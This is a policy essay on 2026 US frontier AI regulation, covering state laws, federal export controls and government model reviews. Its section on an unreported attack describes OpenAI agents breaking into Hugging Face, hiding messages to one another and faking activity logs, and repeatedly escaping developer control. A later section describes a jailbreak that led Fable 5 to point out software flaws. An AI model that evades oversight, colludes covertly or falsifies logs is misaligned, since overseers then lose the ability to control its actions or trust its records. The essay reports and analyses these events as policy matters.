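California and New York require the largest developers of frontier models to write and publish a safety framework, and California can penalise a company for departing from the framework it published. The two states' laws set almost no technical limits. Neither state requires official approval before a release, and neither can keep a model off the market the way China's internet regulator can.

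Holding developers to their own published safety rules is an unusual way to deal with the pacing problem, because the legislature acts once and the companies keep the rules up to date. Anthropic put four versions of its framework into effect between February and May 2026, and each in turn became the version California could enforce, without new legislation. But companies can also weaken their rules when they update them.

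### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, Senate Bill 1047 by state senator Scott Wiener, was stricter. It would have made developers determine whether their models could cause mass death or cripple public infrastructure. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, it would also have required yearly outside audits and a kill switch. OpenAI opposed the bill, and eight of the state's members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom calling the concerns behind it hypothetical. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He argued in his veto message that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

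Wiener's narrower bill, SB 53, dropped the audits and the kill switch. California State Assembly staff wrote that an early draft "does not prescribe any particular standards" and only asks developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Newsom signed the final version in September 2025, less than nine months after Wiener introduced it. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* counts from the launch of ChatGPT instead, and finds that this "relatively light touch" legislation took almost three years.

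A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have sped up state AI policy by about two years. That estimate seems slightly high, since SB 53 took effect fifteen months after the veto, though California still has no audit requirement.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. *California Senate Bill 53* (AGORA, 2025) defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, including its affiliates' revenue. Most of the demanding duties apply only to large frontier developers.

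A large developer must publish its framework on its website and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, among them:

- how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, and which safeguards follow
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects the weights of unreleased models from theft
- how it manages the risks of models it uses only internally, including a model that gets around human oversight

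The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few ways, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. A framework can therefore satisfy the law without covering most everyday harms from chatbots.

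A developer must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must state basic facts such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. All of this can go into the system card, the safety document that leading companies already publish with a new model, so the duty probably adds little to a launch schedule. Large developers also explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a modified model has changed enough to need a new report, which gives considerable discretion to a company that updates its models every few weeks.

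A large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

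A large developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. A company could therefore loosen a rule, release a model under the looser version and justify the change afterwards.

SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The penalty applies to missing documents, unreported incidents and misleading statements, as well as to a company's failure to follow its own framework. For the smallest company in the upper tier, $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue, far below the AI Act's 3%. The law's whistleblower protection may be more useful. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a company followed its framework, but safety staff can, and SB 53 forbids companies to retaliate against them for reporting a violation.

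### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after lawmakers agreed to change it. She objected that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, adopted California's thresholds for computation and revenue and several of its definitions.

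Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* describe New York's final law, which differs from California's SB 53 mainly in its deadlines and supervision.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Report a critical safety incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
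| Report an imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Every three months |
| Registration with the state | None | By 1 January 2027 for large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The change most relevant to the speed of law is DIGIT, a new office within New York's Department of Financial Services that can write rules. If a definition turns out badly, New York may be able to fix at least part of the problem without a new statute. In California, only the legislature can change the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, though the Department of Technology will recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update them.

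Before the law applies, New York has already opened a registration portal, and on 17 November the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reported that Hochul said in September she was considering mandatory kill switches. Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which also requires independent audits from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. Kill switches and independent audits were both in California's failed SB 1047, and other states have taken them up again within about two years.

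### Federal attempts to override the states

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's tax bill to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the ban was "far too blunt an instrument" and proposed a national transparency standard instead. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. An attempt to attach a similar measure to the annual defence bill failed that winter.

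Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order can't repeal a state statute, so the agencies would have to persuade a court or rely on Congress. It did not deter state lawmakers. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week later, and Illinois passed its law the following year. The order's criticism of "50 discordant" state standards may have strengthened the case for copying California's thresholds, though Hochul gave a different reason in her memorandum.

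California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said in October 2026 that he had opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Congress has still not passed a comprehensive AI law, but SB 53 allows for one. It does not apply where federal law overrides it, and it lets the Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's.

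### An attack that companies did not have to report

SB 53 had been in force for just over six months when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, Mission Local reported.

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) traces the problem to the definition of a critical safety incident, which is the same in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Three of its four categories require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

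KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, which fits the text better. The exclusion arguably did not apply because OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not trying to provoke deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack was more likely to fail the law's catastrophic-risk condition, because it injured nobody and did limited damage.

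They wrote in July, when outsiders did not know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, after Snow had spoken, METR and Redwood Research, two research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. These findings make it easier to argue that deception took place. Even so, a mandatory report might have revealed little. SB 53 requires the report to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. The report is also exempt from California's public records law.

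Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53." In early September, Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on AI companies to negotiate a safety pact among themselves. They wrote that the pace of AI was "likely to exceed the current speed of government action", in a statement quoted in KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026).

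OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company wanted developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security. The proposal would address much of what went wrong in July, but an expert told Fortune (2026) that new requirements could protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

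### Anthropic rewrites its promise

Anthropic's first framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* of September 2023, matched levels of dangerous capability with the safeguards each would need. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if the safeguards were not ready. SB 53 could turn this kind of promise into an obligation.

On 24 February 2026, eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published version 3.0 without that commitment. The company argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). It also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The new version relies on published risk reports, some outside review and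 a roadmap for safety work, and includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

Anthropic's argument has some force, since a pause by one company would not stop the others. But the company could have foreseen this in 2023, and a promise to pause is most valuable when it is hard to keep. The blogger Zvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments", though he thought breaking them openly was better than doing so silently.

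SB 53 gave California no way to object. It required Anthropic to publish the change and a justification within 30 days, and the company did both at once. The law may also encourage companies to make weaker promises. Before 2026 a company that broke a firm commitment risked embarrassment, but now it also risks a lawsuit, so its lawyers have reason to prefer vague wording. It is hard to tell whether this happened. KQED cites an index by the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, which found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause. But all four were competing intensely as well as facing SB 53, and Anthropic attributed its change to competition. The law does at least require large developers to have a framework.

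### A complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

Two weeks before Anthropic's change, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking a promise that was still in force. OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards for models that pose a high cybersecurity risk, to prevent them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The group alleged that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without those safeguards after the model reached the "high" risk level, Fortune (2026) reported in February.

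OpenAI replied that the group had misread the text. The company said it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous", and it had tried to clarify its intention in the safety report published with the model.

That defence is hard for a regulator to overcome. The company wrote the rule and published the narrower interpretation in the same document that announced the results. SB 53 does not say how a court should read an unclear framework, and it excuses misleading statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If courts resolved ambiguities against the company that wrote the text, as they often do with insurance contracts, developers would have a strong reason to be precise. Otherwise, they would benefit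 from loose wording.

### Consumer law as a second check

Published safety rules are also statements to the public, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has had the power to act against deceptive business practices for decades. In October 2026, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in an investigation that began that summer, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The commission reportedly asked about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* by Axios. Anthropic said the inquiry could force changes to the design of its models. So far, the FTC's public actions have been limited to seeking information.

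California has gone further. Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September, subpoenaed OpenAI on 1 October and sued the company on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit alleges public nuisance and a breach of the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta did not base the case on SB 53. The state says OpenAI gave a misleading account of how safely it tested its models, and that the company told investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

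OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory has found. The company also points to the technical and independent reports it has published since July. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

The older laws let Bonta seek two remedies that SB 53 lacks, the profits from the alleged misconduct and an order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Their penalty is $2,500 per violation, so he would have to prove 400 violations to match one maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53. An order could affect future releases far more than a fine of that size, but a judge would have to issue it and OpenAI could appeal.

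Consumer law also has the side effect of giving cautious companies a reason to say less about risk. *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), brought by Irreplaceable Education Fund and three other advocacy groups, relies on the same California statute to seek an order against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Much of its evidence consists of the companies' own warnings, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". SB 53 partly counters this incentive by requiring large developers to publish their risk assessments.

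### Delays the companies chose

OpenAI and Anthropic have both held back models in 2026, citing their own standards. OpenAI halted the release of GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) quoted OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developer intends. OpenAI had planned to release the model in October, but released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

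On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model by at least six weeks. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a delay to the release, while the Associated Press text in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* says that Anthropic moved pretraining, the first main stage of building a model, from November to January. The second version is more precise. The confusion probably arises because Amodei's essay also says that Anthropic had paused the general release of some new models until it could improve the filters that detect misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of another while it strengthened monitoring.

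Amodei said that no particular incident had caused the six-week delay and that it might last longer if safety work was not far enough along by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% that day. This suggests that investors were not worried about the delay, though a single day's trading is weak evidence.

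Neither company cites a legal requirement. SB 53 could have influenced OpenAI's decision, because releasing a model in breach of a published framework can now bring a penalty. But the penalty is small, and it applies only if the alignment standards that GPT-6.1 Astra missed are in the framework and not just in internal policy. Wider scrutiny put more pressure on OpenAI than SB 53 did. Bonta had begun his investigation that month, and the European Commission was already questioning developers. Another public failure would have given both more evidence.

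The law is an even less likely explanation for Anthropic's delay. SB 53's release duties apply to models that reach outside users, and the law does not regulate when a company may start training. Anthropic did have political reasons to show restraint. The Democrats had just won the House of Representatives after a campaign in which AI was a major issue, and their leader there, Hakeem Jeffries, had promised to make regulating AI a priority. Amodei announced the delay in the same essay as his legislative proposals, so he was at least partly trying to influence future law.

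Amodei proposes mandatory testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. He also discusses slowing development by law, either by limiting the computing power that companies use for AI research or, as he prefers, by blocking the training or deployment of a model that reaches a set level of capability until its safeguards catch up. A federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause is necessary.

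This proposal closely resembles the promise that Anthropic dropped in February, except that it would bind every American developer. That would answer the company's main objection to pausing alone, although the proposal would not cover developers in China. It would also lose SB 53's ability to keep pace with the technology, because officials would have to set the capability levels and revise them as models improve. METR estimated, according to the Associated Press, that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. A threshold that took Congress three years to agree on would probably be out of date before it applied, so the proposal's success depends on how much discretion lawmakers would give the federal center.

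## US government restrictions on three new models in summer 2026

Amodei's proposal would need new legislation, but federal officials had already found a way to take a model off the market without it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department, using export-control powers that Congress had granted in 2018, sent Anthropic a letter that led the company to switch off two new models. Two weeks later OpenAI limited its new model to about 20 companies at the government's request, though no law required it to.

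| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on access to frontier models |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Commerce bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic disables them for everyone |
| 23 June | An Anthropic customer sues the government |
| 26 June | Some US organisations regain Mythos 5, and OpenAI opens GPT-5.6 to about 20 approved companies |
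| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI makes GPT-5.6 generally available |

### Three days on the market

In April, Anthropic gave an earlier model, Mythos, to a limited group of companies and institutions because it thought the model was too good at finding software flaws to distribute widely. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reports that about 200 firms had access by early June. On 9 June, Anthropic released its successor in two versions. Anyone could use Fable 5, but automatic filters sent some requests, including those about cybersecurity and biology, to an older model. Mythos 5 was the same model with fewer safeguards, available only to trusted cyber defenders.

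The letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic now needed a licence to give either model to any foreign national anywhere, including its own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter, carried by News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers that night and left its other models running.

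On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for "certain trusted partners", which Anthropic described as US organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Four days later Commerce withdrew the whole order, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Users had gone without it for 19 days, almost a third of the average time between releases of OpenAI's leading models in 2026.

This is an unusually clear case of a rule constraining a developer. Anthropic had already released Fable 5 and wanted to keep selling it. It switched off only the two models that Lutnick had named, said publicly that it disagreed, and restored Fable 5 the day after the restriction ended.

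### How using a model became an export

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology for national security reasons. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the detailed rules, the Export Administration Regulations. If a company in California gives controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in the same building, the regulations treat this as an export to the engineer's home country, known as a "deemed export". Commerce went further and treated letting a foreign national use a model as an export of the model.

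BIS needed only one letter because it can notify a single company that particular exports now need a licence. This kind of notice, an "is informed" letter, takes effect at once, without the public consultation that normally comes before a federal rule. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, notes that BIS had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but they don't have to approve an "is informed" letter. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that no interagency review took place and that the law required none (S&P Global, 2026).

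Lutnick cited two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the 2018 Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation on exports that could reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

The letter did not bar American users, but Anthropic could not reliably distinguish them from other users in real time, and the duty applied immediately. More time might not have solved the problem. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that many people reach a model through a business's own tools, which send requests to Anthropic automatically. If an American firm's Canadian or Indian employees use its sales software, Anthropic sees only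 requests from the firm. The second letter avoided this problem by approving whole organisations and exempting foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic.

### Whether the legal theory holds

Lawyers disagree about which parts of an AI model export law can cover. Rozenshtein, who called the legal basis plausible, distinguished three possible targets. The model's weights fit best because they are the technology itself, but ordinary users never receive them, so a control on weights would mostly have affected Anthropic's foreign employees, including some researchers who could have fixed the problem. The government could also target dangerous answers, because the regulations define technology as information needed to develop or use a controlled item, and instructions for a cyberattack might qualify. The third target, any use of the running model, is the broadest and the hardest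 to defend.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that using Fable 5 is not a deemed export, because a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as a release, and a person who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the weights, design or code. The essay also rejects the idea that Commerce was controlling dangerous answers, because Lutnick named the two models and did not say which controlled items their answers could help someone build.

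Earlier government practice also counts against the order. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and those opinions were still on its website in June. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to give BIS the power to control remote access, which the House would have had little reason to do if BIS already had that power.

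The government's best counterargument is probably distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. If answers can carry that much of a model's ability, using the model starts to look like receiving part of it. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to compiled software, the version of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes work out the source code from the compiled version, yet the regulations don't treat sharing that version with a foreigner in the United States as an export. Distillation may recover more of a model than engineers usually recover from a compiled program, which would weaken the analogy.

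The order's breadth is another weakness, because the military intelligence regulation concerns particular countries, while Lutnick's letter covered citizens of every country, including allies. The interim-controls provision seems to fit better, but Commerce had never applied it, or any other export control, to a particular frontier model.

No court has settled these legal questions. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the order a week later, which probably left the court little to decide. The department can therefore use the same legal theory again.

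### The dispute over the risk

Officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests that gets round a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, had found one that led Fable 5 to point out software vulnerabilities. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the result as a working cyberweapon. He said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* cites an official who likewise said the administration had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release.

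Anthropic gave a very different account. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company says that the less capable models it tested, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. The company argued that no developer can make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

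Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. Asked who had carried it out, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers tested the original and improved safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong. If that is accurate, the order looks out of proportion to the risk, though the government has not published its evaluation, and safeguards that are strong overall can still have a serious gap.

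Part of the disagreement is about which risks justify a restriction. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts two approaches. In the first, which Anthropic argued for, the government restricts a model only if it gives an adversary something that other available tools don't. In the second, a dangerous ability is enough to justify a restriction, even if other available tools have it too. Hoefer thinks critics underrate the second approach, because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread. The second approach is also much easier for officials to apply, since they don't need to know what every rival model can do. That ease is a reason to worry, because almost every frontier model has some ability that officials could call dangerous.

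### What the speed cost

The order's main advantage was speed. It relied on a power that Congress had created eight years earlier, and it changed a product within hours. Publishing a proposed rule and waiting for comments would have taken months, during which anyone who had heard of the jailbreak could have used it.

That speed harmed Anthropic and its customers. Officials may have raised the problem with the company beforehand, but customers lost a service overnight without warning. Anthropic received only spoken evidence at first. Lutnick's letter became public only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and published it four days after he sent it. The Italian data protection authority acted just as abruptly against ChatGPT in 2023, but it listed its objections and, twelve days later, published the nine measures it wanted.

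Challenging such an order is also difficult. Lutnick's letter explained how to apply for a licence, but the application would go to the department that had imposed the restriction. The 2018 Act exempts export-control decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make rules and how courts review them. A challenger therefore has to make a harder argument, such as that the department exceeded its powers.

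Anthropic negotiated instead. Its technical staff met Commerce officials on 15 June, and its co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick. The company trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but it also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the company also agreed to look for security risks proactively, work with the government on procedures for future models and report malicious activity. These commitments have no published end date, although the order lasted 18 days. Lutnick warned that he could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic broke the commitments or circumstances changed.

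Other developers can't tell from this what would bring them a similar letter. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee that questioned Kessler, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler replied that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security."

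The order may also have weakened the industry it was meant to protect. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warns in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push foreign buyers towards other suppliers and encourage other countries to develop alternatives, as happened with satellites and encryption. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and cited it as a reason to support European AI. But Reinsch is equally pessimistic about lax controls, because widely sold American technology tends to reach China and Russia eventually.

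### Thirty days of voluntary access

The administration already had a gentler method on paper. Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 a week before Anthropic released Fable 5. The text in Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave several agencies 60 days to do two things:

- create a classified test of a model's hacking ability, which the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models"
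- design a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to such models for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" for early access

Under the order, the 30 days come before a model's release to trusted partners, so the public could wait longer than a month. Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, instead describes them as coming before the model's public release. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, advise developers to allow for the review in their release schedules. Thirty days is nearly half the average interval between OpenAI's leading models, though the review would add less than that if it ran alongside the company's own final tests.

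On his first day back in office, in January 2025, Trump had revoked President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which contained some tasks similar to those in the new order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the new order as part of a shift in focus since Biden's, from making AI systems share human values to protecting them against outside threats such as cyberattacks. It warns that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if large developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

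### GPT-5.6 and the power behind a request

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to the government for about a month, and its chief executive Sam Altman had discussed it at the White House in early June. The company expected that it might have to stagger the release but, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions*, did not expect the government to approve each customer. On 26 June about 20 companies got access. Altman wrote that he did not object to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers", TechCentral reported.

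The White House cleared a wider launch after technical tests and talks with OpenAI executives, and the model became available to everyone on 9 July. The government may not have caused all of the 13-day wait. In its announcement, OpenAI cited uncertainty about the model's abilities as a reason for a phased release, so it might have started with a small group anyway. Still, the company said that it had limited the preview at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default. OpenAI needed the administration's goodwill and had little to gain from blaming it, so the statement is fairly strong evidence of the government's role.

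The executive order gave the government no power to require OpenAI's cooperation. Its section on frontier models cannot be read as authorising mandatory licences, and the voluntary framework did not yet exist. But the order leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the export controls that Commerce had used against Anthropic two weeks earlier. OpenAI could cooperate and expect a broad release within weeks, or launch without approval and risk a letter like Anthropic's. OpenAI described the limited preview as "the strongest path to broader availability". Kessler later made the threat explicit at the House hearing, saying companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route.

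Companies also faced milder pressures to take part. Levi and colleagues expect companies that stay out to be at a disadvantage when they seek government contracts or selection as trusted partners. Ropes & Gray (2026) notes that voluntary schemes tend to become the expected standard of care once most of an industry has joined. But these pressures build over years and would hardly explain why OpenAI changed a launch within weeks.

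Transformer concluded in June that a company now needed the government's permission to release a frontier model. That was close to true for Anthropic and OpenAI that summer, at least for models with strong hacking skills, but it would be an exaggeration as a general rule because the government treated the two companies differently. Under threat of prosecution, Anthropic lost a product it had already launched, while OpenAI negotiated the terms of a launch it could still plan.

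The difference may partly reflect politics. Anthropic had been in a dispute with the Defense Department for months over limits on military use of its models, and in March the department had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth welcomed the export order. The difference may equally reflect timing, since Anthropic had released its models before officials acted and OpenAI had not.

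### A framework that outsiders could not read

According to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), the administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using it. CBS News (2026) reported on 10 September that the White House had still not published the framework.

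Public knowledge of the framework comes largely from people who heard about the White House's meetings with companies. According to Axios' *Scoop*, a covered model is a closed one (the developer keeps the weights) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but the framework does not clearly define those capabilities or risks. During the 30-day review the developer has to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Officials from several parts of the administration take part, and no single office is in charge.

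The limit on employees' access could hurt developers more than the wait, because AI companies use their newest models to write code and run research. A month of restricted access could slow work on the next model even if the release date doesn't move. Officials reduced this risk by encouraging companies to submit models as close as possible to public release. By then, though, a developer has fixed most of its plans, so a serious finding would be hard to act on.

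The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. The practical reason is that a developer can limit a closed model to 20 companies and widen access later, but it can't recall files that people have already copied. China's filing requirement also seems not to restrict publishing weights. The exclusion weakens the case for holding back closed models, however, because holding back an American model delays attackers only while other models can't do the same thing. If Anthropic's tests are right that Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws as Fable 5, an attacker could have kept using Kimi throughout the 19 days when Fable 5 was unavailable.

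Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reported that groups from both left and right wanted the White House to publish the framework, and that open-source developers had largely missed the preview. Large companies that have read it have an advantage over start-ups because they can design their release process around it. The executive order requires only the hacking benchmarks to be classified. Keeping those secret is reasonable, because developers could use a published test to tune a model to stay under the threshold, but that reason doesn't apply to the definition of a covered model or the steps of the review. Classifying the benchmarks also makes planning harder, because a company may not know whether its model is covered until it asks the NSA.

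### Testing at the Commerce Department

CAISI had been testing models under voluntary agreements long before the June order. OpenAI and Anthropic signed theirs in August 2024 and have since renegotiated them to suit the Trump administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American laboratory now took part, though Meta was not among the five. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some of them on unreleased models.

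The agreements cover testing before and after release. Developers may hand over versions with some or all of the safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). This lets officials measure what a model could do for someone who jailbroke it.

The agreements had little visible effect on releases before the summer of 2026. Anthropic worked with the US government on testing Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but the government still objected within three days of the release. Hoefer blames the lack of a published standard specifying which test results lead to which restrictions. Without one, the government can still restrict a model after its developer has cooperated fully and launched in good faith.

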